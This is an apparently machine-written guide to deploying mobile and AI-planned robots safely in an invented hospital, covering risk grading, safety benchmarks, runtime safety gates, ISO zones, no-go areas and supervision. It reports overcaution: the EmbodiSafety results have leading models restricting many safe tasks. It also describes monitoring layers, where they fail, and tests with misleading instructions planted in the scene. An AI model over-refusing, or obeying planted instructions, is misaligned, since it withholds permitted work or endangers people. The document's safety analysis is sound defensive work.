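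Makers generally rate the safety laser scanners on mobile robots at performance level d, so the bedside round would need more protection than a scanner gives. Slowing the robots down would not solve the problem, because the clamping calculation for a hard cart gave a limit of 0.07 m/s, at which a robot needs almost five minutes to cover 20 m. It is better for the robots to bring the meals to the ward kitchen and for staff to carry the trays to the beds, which cuts patients' exposure to the robots to roughly the level of the medicine run. The plan keeps the robots out of patients' rooms for the same reason. The hospital gives up some of the staff time it hoped to save, but the person with the tray can check the patient's name, allergies and ability to swallow.

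The risk graph doesn't cover those checks because it deals only with hazards that a safety control can stop. A scanner cannot detect that a tray with nuts has gone to a patient with an allergy. On the medicine run, an uncollected box may well be more dangerous than the cart. This requires separate measures, such as a lock that only the receiving nurse's badge opens and a rule that the robot returns to the pharmacy if nobody comes within ten minutes.

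The grades are also coarse. Two assessors may disagree on whether a porter pushing a linen cage could get out of the way, and that one answer moves the linen run from c to d. The hospital should grade avoidance for the least able person likely to be there, and write the reason beside each grade so a later assessor can tell when it no longer applies.

### What the description of a task has to include

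"Deliver medicine" is too vague to assess. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* names two causes. In what it calls the semantic-physical gap, an abstract instruction leaves out the geometry, forces and contact that decide whether carrying it out is safe. In the action-consequence gap, the same command has different physical results depending on the state of the robot and its surroundings, so nobody can tell from the command alone whether to allow it. An entry on the task list has to supply what the command omits. For the medicine run, it could read:

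| Attribute | Entry for the medicine run | A change that makes it a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | Up to 40 kg in a closed compartment | A heavier load, or one that shifts |
| Tools | None | An arm or a tow hook |
| Objects | Sealed boxes from the pharmacy | Loose vials, sharps, gas cylinders |
| Contact | None with patients; staff touch only the lid | Handing anything to a patient |
| Human proximity | Passes people in ward corridors at up to 0.5 m/s | Entering rooms, or running at visiting time |
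| Supervision | A supervisor on shift; a named nurse receives the box | A shift with no named receiver |

Each attribute can change the risk on its own. If the hospital fitted a hook and let the robot tow a 120 kg linen cage, the brakes would have to stop 240 kg, and the stopping distance from full speed would be about 2.0 m, even if the route and the objects were unchanged. Contact changes what counts as a safe state. The survey points out that an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is bearing a load or physically interacting with someone. For example, a robot that stops while helping a patient out of a chair may drop her.

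The entry should also state what counts as success, for example that the right box reaches the right nurse within 20 minutes. The survey defines trustworthiness as sustained *safe success*. By this definition, a robot is not trustworthy if its high average success rate hides rare severe failures, or if it stays safe by refusing to work.

### Levels of Earned Autonomy

Wybe Labs proposes a scheme for recording such decisions, Levels of Earned Autonomy (LEA), in a September 2026 preprint by Eide and Holt. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and no regulator or standards body has adopted the scheme. LEA has five dimensions. It classifies authorisations instead of robots, and each authorisation applies to one identified robot doing one class of task at one site.

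| Dimension | Grades | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A0, a person drives the robot remotely; A1, assisted; A2, supervised tasks; A3, conditional; A4, limited high autonomy; A5, open | The scheme offers no route to A5 |
| Contact | C0, none; C1, proximity and interaction; C2, physical assistance; C3, clinical acts and acts on the body | C2 at most A2, with live supervision; C3 at most A1 |
| Environment | E0, controlled industrial site; E1, certified institution; E2, private household | Evidence from a lower class does not count in a higher one |
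| Learning | LM0, none; LM1, controlled updates; LM2, learns on site; LM3, learns across a fleet | LM0 and LM1 at most A4; LM2 at most A3; LM3 at most A2, unless each site controls the updates |
| Status | Provisional, earned, suspended, revoked | Missing the targets suspends the authorisation and lowers autonomy by one level |

Eide and Holt work through the example of a meal round in a care home. The robot starts at A2, C1, E1 and LM1 with provisional status, and may reach A3 after supervised running. The hypothetical medicine run would probably start at the same grades. A robot that injected insulin would be in class C3, so the injection would remain the nurse's act, and the robot could be at most an instrument under her continuous supervision. Learning is limited because a robot that has learned on site for a month differs from the one the assessors tested.

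Because each authorisation covers one robot doing one task, six robots that each do three tasks need 18 authorisations, or more if each ward counts as a site. If a robot breaks down and the supplier sends a spare, the spare has no authorisation and cannot take over the run. This is sensible if the spare runs different software, but an identical spare should need only a check of its brakes, scanners and map, since a full new trial would add little.

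The contact dimension has a more serious weakness, because its grade depends on the closest contact that the task *requires*. The medicine run requires no contact with patients, yet the robot passes people whom a light push could knock over. A hospital using the scheme would have to grade the contact that could happen on the route. The environment class is also broad, because a dental clinic and a locked dementia ward could both be E1.

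It makes sense to cap physical assistance and clinical acts, but Eide and Holt support the cap on physical assistance with a study of older people's perceptions of social robots. Such a study can show what people would accept, but not that A2 is safe and A3 is not.

The scheme's automatic responses also need adjusting for a ward. After any exception, a robot must secure what it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait. But if a patient has fallen beside its wheels, it should stay where it is. Any harm to a vulnerable person revokes the authorisation at once, so one bruise on the dementia ward could end robot deliveries there in the middle of the night, and the hospital would need a porter who could take over.

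### Robots that take instructions in ordinary language

Both the risk graph and this kind of authorisation work only if somebody can list the tasks, but the list is open-ended for robots that take spoken or written instructions. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a humanoid that is asked to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf, then walks to the table, picks up the can and takes it to the shelves. Google divides the work between two models. One interprets the request and plans the steps, and the other turns images and words into movements. According to Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the planning model can also call web search or any function that a developer defines.

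Suppose the invented hospital had such a robot, with an arm, and a nurse said, "Take this to Mrs Hall and help her with it." The task would be transport with some physical assistance if "this" were a blanket, but a clinical act if it were a cup of tablets.

The hospital cannot assess every possible request, but it can assess classes of tasks and make the robot match each request to one of them. A request that matches no approved class goes to a member of staff. A list of forbidden requests would instead let through anything its writers did not think of. Limiting the robot to approved classes makes it less flexible, and flexibility is the main reason to buy such a robot. This approach also depends on the model recognising that tablets are medicine.

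### ASIMOV-2.0

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested how well general AI models judge physical danger. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, built a benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts:

- *Injury* has 319 written scenarios based on reports from American emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model chooses from a list the likeliest injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action.
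- *Video* has 287 computer-generated clips of five to ten seconds, of which 94 show a realistic injury. The model judges the risk and names the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury.
- *Constraints* has 164 generated images, each paired with a limit on the robot, such as a maximum load. The model points to the objects it may handle, and a single point on a forbidden object counts as a violation.

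People labelled the answers, and the researchers dropped items on which they disagreed too much.

The leading models of September 2025 did best with text. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury with an average accuracy of 92.3%, but the top models scored only 74% on the effect of an action and 66% on how severe the injury would be afterwards. Claude Opus 4.1 was 27% less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, and GPT-5 was 40% less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the last moment for intervention by an average of 0.75 s, during which the invented hospital robot would travel 0.9 m at full speed.

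Models did worst on the limits of the robot's own body, violating them in 38.6% to 75% of cases, most often when the limit concerned the shape or type of gripper. Smaller models generally scored lower than larger ones, which matters because a robot often needs a small, fast model that runs on board. More computation before answering helped, especially for the smaller models. Training on only 200 examples of images and constraints also brought a Google robotics model below the violation rate of every other major model.

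The violation rates should not be read as accident rates, because the team selected only images in which people agreed that at least one object broke the rule, and a hospital corridor contains far fewer such cases. The comparison between companies also needs some caution, because the team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on scenarios that the model had helped to write.

These violation rates don't show whether a model would refuse the care-home resident's request for insulin. The test's constraints are mostly limits such as payload, gripper width, temperature and sterility, and they don't include who is allowed to give medicine to whom. Eide and Holt therefore go too far when they cite rates above 30% as evidence that leading models fail in such cases.

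### Newer models

Google introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. According to Parada, it tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe calls to the movement model, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is unsure. Hansen and Xu say that Gemini Robotics ER 2 beats its predecessor and rival models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby, but Google ran these tests on its own product.

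A benchmark from universities in Hong Kong and mainland China includes rival companies' models on equal terms. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, gave 16 models 1,632 tasks, each with a single picture or a short sequence of pictures. A model had to choose one of six responses:

1. go ahead
2. refuse
3. ask a question
4. go ahead under stated constraints
5. recover from a failure by itself
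6. hand over to a person

The last two applied only to sequences. The model scored only if its response was right, it had identified the risk correctly and its next step would work. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 56.1% on single pictures and 61.5% on sequences. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% and 57.2%.

Most of the leading models' errors were too cautious. Claude Opus 5.5 never went ahead with a harmful request, and GPT-6 Astra did so in about 1% of cases or fewer. However, Claude Opus 5.5 restricted 49.2% of the single-picture tasks and 42.1% of the sequence tasks that it could safely have done as asked. In sequences that called for constraints, GPT-6 Astra proposed faulty handling in 27.1% of cases even when it had chosen the right response and named the right risk.

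This kind of caution would itself be a problem on a night shift. If a robot queried half of 20 safe requests, it would interrupt the nurse ten extra times. She would soon learn to rephrase a request until the robot agreed, and that habit would also get unsafe requests through.

The scores give only a rough idea of how a robot would do on a ward, because Cui and colleagues used generated images, with GPT-5 as the judge. When three further experts labelled a sample of tasks, their majority view matched the official response in 94.0% of single pictures and 91.7% of sequences, so even a careful person would not score 100%. A supplier's high score on pictures also doesn't show whether its robot would do what users intend over repeated sessions, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports no known benchmark that measures this with real robots and real users.

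### Limits outside the model

Some limits hold whatever the model outputs. A cart without an arm cannot inject insulin, and a compartment that opens only to the receiving nurse's badge stays shut even if the model gets the request wrong. Speed limits in the motor controller and boundaries on where the robot may drive work the same way. These limits come early in the order of remedies, and the hospital can test each in an afternoon.

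Fixed limits don't take account of what an action means. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, point out that a robot arm can follow a collision-free path and still put a phone into a bowl of water. They add checks between the planning model and the arm, and the planner has no standing permission to move anything. The checks work in three stages:

1. A task gate compares the instruction with the current camera images and a written safety policy. It can end the task.
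2. An action gate reviews each proposed movement before it starts. If the gate rejects the movement, the planner has to propose another.
3. A commit gate pauses the arm just before it opens the gripper or pours something, since the scene may have changed since the movement began.

At each gate, a small, fast model gives the proposal a safety score, and the software blocks any proposal that scores at or below a threshold. Approval covers only the proposed task, movement or operation. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as harmful if the robot caused harm or could have, for example by carrying a knife over someone's hand. Some tests included misleading instructions planted in the scene.

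| Planning model | Harmful runs in simulation, without and with the gates | Harmful runs on a real arm, out of 13, without and with the gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 2 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 5 → 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | Not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 2 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 → 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 → 5 |

The gates lengthened the average run by only 1.66% for the two models on which the team measured this, and the share of safe successes rose for every planner. The gains are probably real, but with no harmful runs in 13, the true rate of harmful runs could still be as high as about 21% at the 95% confidence level. The team also gave the planner the written policy when it added the gates and did not test the two separately, so some of the improvement may come from telling the planner the rules. The gates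 are themselves models that use the same camera images as the planner, so both may miss the same object.

Part of the harm that remained with GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 came from unstable movement, which a check on the meaning of an action does little to prevent. On the real arm, the other four models never safely moved a blade near a person's hand or handed over a knife, with or without the gates. They usually held back, which is safe but leaves the task undone.

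A check before each movement also misses a person who steps in halfway through. *Tripwire* (2026) describes robot software that sets its own interrupts to monitor the person throughout each movement. This system made episodes without contact more common with every underlying control program tested. With the best of these programs, the success rate rose from 20.8% to 38.7%, so the robot still failed in most scenes.

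These experiments used robot arms, and a delivery cart can do harm in far fewer ways. For the invented hospital, the evidence favours fixed limits wherever a rule can be expressed physically, with an additional model-based check for instructions that only make sense in context. It does not support using the planning model's judgement as the only safeguard.

### Police robots and public votes

In a hospital, a manager approves the task list. For police robots, some cities have moved this decision to elected politicians. A 2021 California law requires police forces to obtain approval at a public meeting for a policy on their military equipment, a category that includes remotely controlled ground vehicles.

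In 2022 San Francisco's police submitted a draft policy for their small fleet of remotely controlled robots, which they used mainly for bomb disposal. The draft allowed police to kill with a robot if lives were at imminent risk and no other use of force would work. Supporters had a precedent in Dallas, where police in 2016 used a robot with an explosive charge to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. The city's Board of Supervisors approved the San Francisco policy by eight votes to three on 29 November 2022. After protests, the board reversed itself a week later, banned lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

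Since then the city has loosened control over other police technology. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which allows police to use drones in pursuits and to try new surveillance tools for up to a year before the board rules on them. It did not authorise lethal robots. The 2021 law requires a force to get approval before it uses the equipment, but after a trial year the board is judging a tool that officers already rely on.

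The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, wants regulation to specify permitted uses in detail rather than leave them to police forces or individual officers. It also wants to bar forces from using data collected for an authorised purpose for an unauthorised one. Its other proposals include advance notice of where patrol robots will go and a requirement that suppliers be able to disable robots that a force uses unlawfully.

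San Francisco's reversal shows that a public vote may not settle the question. But the vote made the police write down the most extreme use before anyone needed it, so opponents could object to a specific sentence. A hospital doesn't need a vote to let its linen robots carry pillows. Using the robots' cameras to check on sleeping patients would change their purpose, however, and patients' representatives should have a say before the night manager, who would gain most from it, can switch it on.

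## Where may the robot not go?

A no-go area is a place the robot may not enter, such as a patient's room in the invented hospital. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, uses "restricted" and "confined" for zones where robots do run and the deployer limits or excludes people, because the robots protect people less well there. A porter who reads "restricted zone" on a basement door might think robots are kept out, and walk in among them. "Robots at work, trained staff only" would be a safer sign.

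### The zones in ISO 3691-4

ISO (2023) calls any defined area in which a truck operates an operating zone. The parts of it where a person can be exposed to a hazard are operating hazard zones, such as where the truck picks up a load or where clearances are low. A restricted zone is an enclosed space meant to keep out unauthorised people, and a confined zone is one meant to keep out everybody. To authorise someone, the deployer must designate them and train them on the specific hazards.

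| Zone | Who may be there | Protection and speed, as far as free sources confirm them | Invented hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | People who work around the trucks | Rated speed, if person detection is active and more than 500 mm is clear on both sides and ahead | Basement corridor |
| Operating hazard | The same people, with a warning | 0.3 m/s with person detection muted; floor marking or extra warnings | Docking points in the charging bay |
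| Restricted | Authorised people only | An enclosure; no speed in the free extracts | A linen store with a locked door |
| Confined | Nobody | An enclosure; no speed in the free extracts | None |

Both speeds come from *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles*, a brochure by the testing company TÜV Rheinland that reprints two rows of a longer table. The rows are from the 2020 edition, and ISO updated the annex that contains them in 2023, so a planner should check them against the current text. The vendor Fabrico writes in its blog that vehicles in a confined zone may run with reduced protective measures, which fits ISO's definition but is not a basis for setting a speed.

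ISO also changed the definitions. The 2020 edition described a restricted zone as a physically separate space that only authorised people were permitted to enter. The current wording refers to an enclosure intended to prevent access. A line of tape on the floor meets neither definition.

The 0.3 m/s limit, which also appears in R15.08, does not make contact harmless. Under the assumptions of the earlier clamping example, a 120 kg robot moving at that speed would press a person against a wall with about 520 N, roughly four times that example's force limit. The low speed gives people time to step aside, so it protects only those who notice the robot and have somewhere to go. Porters in the charging bay meet both conditions, but many patients on the dementia ward do not, so the hospital should never let the robots mute person detection on that ward.

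### Preparing the operating zone

Annex A of the standard contains the requirements for preparing operating zones. It is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to meet it. Judging by the rows that TÜV Rheinland reprints, the work on each stretch of a route goes roughly like this:

1. Measure the gap between the robot and any continuous fixed structure, such as a wall, on both sides. Where the robot drives towards a wall or a docking station, measure the gap ahead as well.
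2. Note whether person detection is active there or whether the integrator wants to mute it.
3. Look up the zone class and the top speed for that combination.
4. Add what the row demands. This can include floor markings, extra warnings or a stop control within 600 mm, and the row also settles whether the robot may restart by itself.

A confined zone also needs protection at the openings where trucks drive in and out, because people can use the same openings.

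The measurements have to include the load, since ISO defines a truck's path as the area that the truck and its load sweep. An empty robot 0.6 m wide in the middle of a 2.0 m corridor has 0.7 m on each side and may run at its rated speed. If linen bags stick out 0.25 m on each side, the clearance falls to 0.45 m per side and the robot no longer qualifies under that row. Parked beds are not fixed structures, so they might not be counted in the calculation, although they can pin a person just as a wall can. The hospital should measure the corridor with the beds in it.

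A zone's speed limit applies whether or not anyone is there. Control Engineering's *Ensuring AGV safety with standards compliance* notes that trucks currently slow down to allow for people even when the area is empty. A limit of 0.5 m/s lengthens a trip down a 60 m ward corridor from 50 seconds to two minutes, even at night. The delay is acceptable on a ward because a fixed limit is easy to check and does not depend on the robot detecting every person.

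A corridor that meets Annex A protects people only in part. According to TÜV Rheinland, the standard requires a truck to stop before its rigid parts touch a stationary person, but it does not cover people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. It therefore does not cover a patient who steps out of a bedroom into the truck's path.

The exclusions in the ISO standard's scope are also a good starting point for a list of no-go areas. They are the additional hazards of strong magnetic fields, freezers, potentially explosive environments and ionising radiation. In a hospital, these hazards occur in the MRI suite, the cold store, any store for flammable solvents and the radiotherapy rooms. The robot should stay out of each of these places unless its manufacturer has assessed it for use there.

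### How to keep a robot off a staircase

Suppose the ward corridor passes the top of an open staircase. A 120 kg robot that goes over the edge could kill someone below. ISO's examples of ways to define an operating zone include navigation systems, signs, floor markings and fences. ISO doesn't rank them, although they differ greatly in how easily a robot can get past them.

A gate is the strongest option because it works even if the robot's map, sensors and software are all wrong. At 1.2 m/s the loaded robot has 86 J of kinetic energy (½ × 120 kg × (1.2 m/s)²), which the hinges and latch have to withstand. The gate also has to reach low enough to block the robot's front, since a low cart can drive under a rope. A staircase is usually an escape route, so the gate should open towards the stairs, which is also the direction in which a robot would push it. It needs a latch that a person can release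 with one hand but that a push from a cart cannot open. A low kerb would stop the wheels without a latch, but patients with walking frames would trip over it. Gates usually fail because someone props them open, for instance while porters carry a mattress downstairs.

Sensor fields come next if they are safety-rated. According to TÜV Rheinland, person detection and brake control both require performance level d, the same level as for the medicine run. The ordinary scanner is little help at a staircase because it scans horizontally and detects only open space beyond the top step. The robot needs another sensor that points at the floor ahead. If this sensor points 0.3 m in front of the robot, the robot can stop in time only at 0.42 m/s or less. A cheaper method is to fit a solid panel at ankle height, so that the scanner detects the no-go area as an obstacle. This can fail if the scanner is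 dirty or the panel is clear plastic, and a scanner that the software has muted for docking no longer stops the robot for the panel.

Controlling doors and lifts works well for closed rooms. The robots' badge does not open the door of the MRI suite, and the lift does not take them to floors without a delivery point. The door and lift controllers enforce these limits even if a robot's map is wrong. Door control fails when someone wedges a door open or holds it for the robot. If a robot gets out of the lift on the wrong floor and the floors look alike, it may keep using the map, and the no-go areas, of a different ward. A marker at each landing, which the robot has to read before it leaves the lift, prevents this.

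### Lines on the map

Most no-go areas exist only in the navigation software. The software divides the floor plan into small cells, someone draws the forbidden areas on a copy of the plan, and the route planner treats the cells inside them as solid. Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package, has one filter for these keep-out areas and another that caps the speed in chosen areas. Drawing the areas takes minutes and needs no building work. But they limit the routes the robot plans, and their boundaries are only as accurate as the robot's estimate of its own position.

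The line therefore has to be set back from the edge of the stairs by the robot's stopping distance plus its localisation error, which is the difference between its calculated and true positions. The table gives this distance for an assumed error of 0.10 m, measured from the top step to the foremost point of the robot or its load.

| Speed at the line | Reaction | Braking | Localisation error | Line lies back by | With half the braking |
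|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.72 m | 0.10 m | 1.4 m | 2.1 m |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.18 m | 0.10 m | 0.6 m | 0.8 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.05 m | 0.10 m | 0.3 m | 0.34 m |

Slowing the robot down is better than moving the line, as the last column shows. On a wet floor that halves the braking, a robot at full speed needs another 0.7 m to stop, while one at 0.3 m/s needs only about 5 cm more. A 1.4 m margin may also close most of a landing to the robots, whereas a 0.3 m margin rarely matters.

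The robot needs a separate line where it starts to slow down. To get from 1.2 down to 0.3 m/s before the no-go line, it has to start reacting about 1.6 m from the top step. If the speed cap fails and the robot reaches the no-go line at full speed, its front will be about 1 m past the edge before it can stop, so it will fall. Both lines are in the same map, so one error can disable both.

A buffer also covers only ordinary localisation error. A robot that mistakes one stretch of corridor for another can be wrong about its position by several metres, which is more than any practical buffer covers. Outdated maps cause similar trouble. If the hospital turns a storeroom into a bedroom, the map may still show it as a place for deliveries. If the integrator rescans the building and the new map has a different origin, every no-go area drawn on the old map may be shifted by half a metre, so somebody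 has to check the lines against the actual walls after each new scan.

Written and spoken instructions are the weakest method. "Don't send robots to the third floor during the renovation" works only if everyone on shift has heard it, and an agency nurse may not have. If a robot takes instructions in ordinary language, "stay away from the stairs" works only if its planning model recognises the stairs and applies the rule each time. Instructions are still useful for closures that last an hour, but the hospital shouldn't rely on them where a mistake could be fatal.

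For each no-go area, the hospital can choose a main method that suits the possible harm and a backup that does not fail for the same reason:

| Place | Harm to prevent | Main method | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the staircase | The robot falls on someone | Latched gate | Floor sensor, with a cap of 0.3 m/s |
| MRI suite | The magnet pulls the robot in | Locked door that the robots' badge does not open | No-go area on the map |
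| Patients' rooms | Contact with someone who cannot move away | No-go area on the map, 0.5 m back from the door at 0.5 m/s | Scanner that stops the robot for people |
| Fire doorways | The door cannot close | Map rule: drive through, never stop | Staff who can push the robot clear |
| Scene of an emergency | The robot blocks the team | Folding barrier with a solid lower panel | Temporary closure, sent from the nurses' station |

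The robot has to rely mainly on the map to stay out of patients' rooms because nurses keep many of the doors open to see the patients. This is acceptable only because a robot that strays into a room at 0.5 m/s does far less harm than one that falls down the stairs.

### A simulated test of runtime checks

A robot that plans its own actions may need checks that continue after an action has started. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate software layer for these checks, between the AI agent that plans the actions and the robot that carries them out. The layer first decides whether the robot may use a given skill in its current setting, then compares the details with a written policy. During the action, it looks for violations and can pause the robot, return it to a safe state or call a person.

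The team tested the layer in Gazebo, a robot simulator, with a robot arm on a mobile base. The simulated robot had six skills and worked under one of four profiles, which set the rules for a relaxed simulation, a restricted real robot, a space shared with people or a test. The team ran 1,000 trials of each method on every task. Half the trials contained an attempt at an unauthorised action, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the others, the team injected one of six violations during the action: too much force, too much speed, too many retries, failure to achieve the intended result, entry into a forbidden zone or a person coming too close.

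The five comparison methods were a robot without checks, fixed rules applied before the start, checks built into each skill, and imitations of two published systems, AutoRT and RoboGuard. AutoRT screens proposed tasks against a written "robot constitution", and RoboGuard filters plans in two stages.

| Method | Unauthorised actions blocked | Violations detected during the action | Violations after which the robot carried on unsafely | Successful recoveries from failures |
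|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Separate layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The fixed rules missed violations that depended on context, including entry to forbidden zones. Before execution began, the imitations of AutoRT and RoboGuard blocked as many unauthorised actions as the separate layer did. The separate layer did better only after execution began, when the imitations could not detect anything.

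The detection rate of 61.3% is of little use to a planner because it is largely an input. The simulation detects each violation at random, with a probability that the researchers set at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the profile, for an average of 0.60. Qin and colleagues recognise the danger of circularity, so they also vary the probability from 0 to 1. Detection then rises from 0% to 96.4%, and the share of violations after which the robot carries on unsafely falls from 79.6% to 0%. This shows how missed detections lead to unsafe behaviour in their model, but not how often a real scanner would miss a person or a doorway. The robot carried on unsafely after 79.6% of violations when the detection probability was zero, but after 100% when the team removed the detector altogether, so some of the layer's advantage comes from something other than detection.

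The results by type of violation are more useful. The layer detected 50.3% of entries to forbidden zones and 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close. The second figure is low because the layer is designed to react to a nearby person only under the profile for spaces shared with people. It also detects a forbidden zone only if the active profile lists that zone. If the invented hospital used such a system and a robot left the lift on the dementia ward with its basement profile still active, the robot would ignore the people near it and the ward's forbidden zones. The marker at the landing should therefore select the profile as well as the map, and a robot that cannot read the marker should use the strictest profile.

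The team also offers a proof that no command can reach the robot without passing the checks, and found no exception in its log of 240,000 decisions. The proof holds because the design has only one route for commands. But a robot can enter a no-go area without a command if it skids, rolls down a ramp or a porter pushes it. The layer also blocked every high-risk request that lacked human approval, but the simulation drew the approvals at random, so the result doesn't show whether a busy nurse would approve the right requests.

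Qin and colleagues did not use a real robot in their experiment, leaving that for later work. Their results support continuing to check an action after it has begun, but they cannot justify replacing a gate with a software layer that does this. *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), an opinion piece in EHS Today, argues for safety systems that are independent of AI navigation. A separate software layer is only partly independent, because it still relies on the robot's own measurements of where it is.

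### Robots that went where they should not

Three incidents on streets and private land involved different gaps. These incidents and the reports of blocked wheelchairs do not show how often such problems happen.

In July 2017 a Knightscope security robot patrolling an office and shopping complex in Washington went down some steps into a fountain. The company later said the robot had skidded on a loose brick surface. When wheels slip, a position calculated from their rotation is wrong, so a boundary drawn on the map may not keep a robot away from a drop. The steps had no barrier that could stop the robot, and any drop sensors it had did not prevent the fall. The hospital's staircase presents the same problem, and a robot falling there could hit people below.

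In September 2022, a Serve Robotics delivery robot in Los Angeles crossed a police line outside Hollywood High School after a bystander lifted the tape. Officers were responding to a report of a shooting that turned out to be false. By the company's account, a human operator was in charge of the robot. The deployment lacked a temporary closure that reached the operator and a rule that nobody may drive a robot past a police line without an officer's permission. A hospital has the same problem when a team is resuscitating a patient in a corridor. Tape or a chair may not keep a robot out, because a scanner at ankle height scans under tape and a visitor may well move the chair to let the robot by.

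In January 2026 a Brightline passenger train in Miami hit a Coco Robotics delivery robot that had stopped on the tracks. The company blamed a hardware failure. Delivery robots have to cross railway lines to reach the streets on the other side, so making level crossings no-go areas would not have solved the problem. A robot may drive over a level crossing but must never stop on it. To avoid queuing on the tracks, it can check that there is room beyond them before it enters. It could still break down halfway across, so the operator needs a way to warn the railway at once and somebody close enough to pull the robot clear.

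The hospital's fire doorways and lift thresholds are the same kind of place. Before entering one, a robot should check that the space beyond is longer than the robot.

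## Who supervises the robot, and can they do it?

When a robot breaks down in a fire doorway, somebody has to push it clear, and the plan has to name that person for every shift. Naming someone is easier than making sure they can do the job on top of their other hospital duties.

### Six roles in the hospital

The invented hospital divides the work into six roles. The accountable owner is the manager who decides whether the robots run and answers for the plan. The site supervisor looks after the robots during one shift and can walk to them. The remote operator works for the supplier in another building and helps robots that get stuck. Porters, pharmacy staff and nurses load and receive the goods, and the maintainer repairs the robots and updates their software. The emergency contact is whoever answers calls to the telephone number printed on each robot, for instance when a visitor finds one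 blocking a door.

*Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions* (Scholtz, 2003) describes five roles that researchers in human-robot interaction often start from: supervisor, operator, mechanic, peer and bystander. A supervisor follows the overall situation, perhaps with several robots. An operator corrects a robot that is not behaving acceptably, a mechanic deals with the hardware, and a peer works beside the robot towards a shared goal. In the hospital, the nurse who takes a box is a peer and the patient who walks past is a bystander.

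Scholtz wanted to know what information people need to interact with a robot, so the scheme leaves out the accountable owner, who may never touch one, and the emergency contact. It is still a useful check on the hospital's list because people change roles. A porter who frees a stuck robot becomes a mechanic instead of a peer, and then needs to know about the brake release rather than the delivery schedule.

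All the entries in this table are invented.

| Role | Authority | Information | Training | Time to respond | Deputy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner (operations director) | Start, suspend or end the service; pay for changes | Monthly counts of stops, late boxes and near misses | Half a day on the plan and the law | One hour after an injury | Medical director |
| Site supervisor (porters' shift leader) | Stop any robot; restart it after looking at it | Live map, alarms, delivery list | Two days, with drills on a loaded robot | Answers in 1 minute, arrives within 5 | A second trained porter on the shift |
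| Remote operator (supplier) | Stop a robot or send it to a waiting bay | The robot's status, and a picture during a call | The hospital's map, ward rules and visiting hours | 1 minute | The supplier's second desk |
| Staff who load or receive | Stop any robot; refuse a load | A message that a box is on its way | Half an hour, repeated every year | 10 minutes for a box | A named colleague |
| Maintainer | Take a robot out of service | Fault reports, list of software changes | The manufacturer's course | By phone in 30 minutes, on site next day | The supplier's field engineer |
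| Emergency contact (switchboard) | Stop the whole fleet | Each robot's number and last position | One page of instructions and a drill | At once | Security desk |

The authority in each row has to be enough for the duty. If the switchboard staff could not stop the fleet, they could only take a message while the robot went on blocking the door. Stopping and restarting also need different rules. An unnecessary stop delays the work by a few minutes, so any member of staff may press the button. A careless restart can hurt someone the robot's scanners have missed, so the supervisor has to look at the robot before restarting it.

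Deputies are the expensive part of supervision. By day a second trained porter is probably in the building anyway, but at night the hospital may have one porter for everything. If that porter is moving a patient to the operating theatre, the supervisor's response takes forty minutes instead of five. A hospital in this position should run fewer robots at night, or none.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, defines a supervisor as a person responsible for the supervision of autonomous mobile machinery. Where relevant, such machinery must have a supervisory function, which the Regulation describes as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information and can give limited orders. The manufacturer has to build it to these requirements:

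- The supervisor receives a complete and accurate view of how the machine is working, moving and positioned, and an alert when a dangerous or unforeseen situation needs them.
- From a distance they can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.
- These orders work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and while its protective devices are operational.
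- If the supervisory function is not active, the machine cannot operate.

The machine's control system must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor gives an order. A remote supervisor therefore cannot make a hospital robot keep driving towards a person its scanner has detected.

A remote restart needs a view of the corridor, which usually means live video. If the hospital has ruled out video to protect patients' privacy, the supervisor has to walk to the robot. The same condition applies to every remote order, including the order to stop. That can hardly be the intention, since a remote stop is most useful when the video link fails. The hospital should ask the supplier what the stop button does in that case.

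Lifts are another problem because the hospital's site description allows a gap in wireless coverage inside them, and a test house could regard a robot without a connection as one whose supervisory function is not active. A cautious solution is to have the robot stand still in the lift and leave only after the connection returns.

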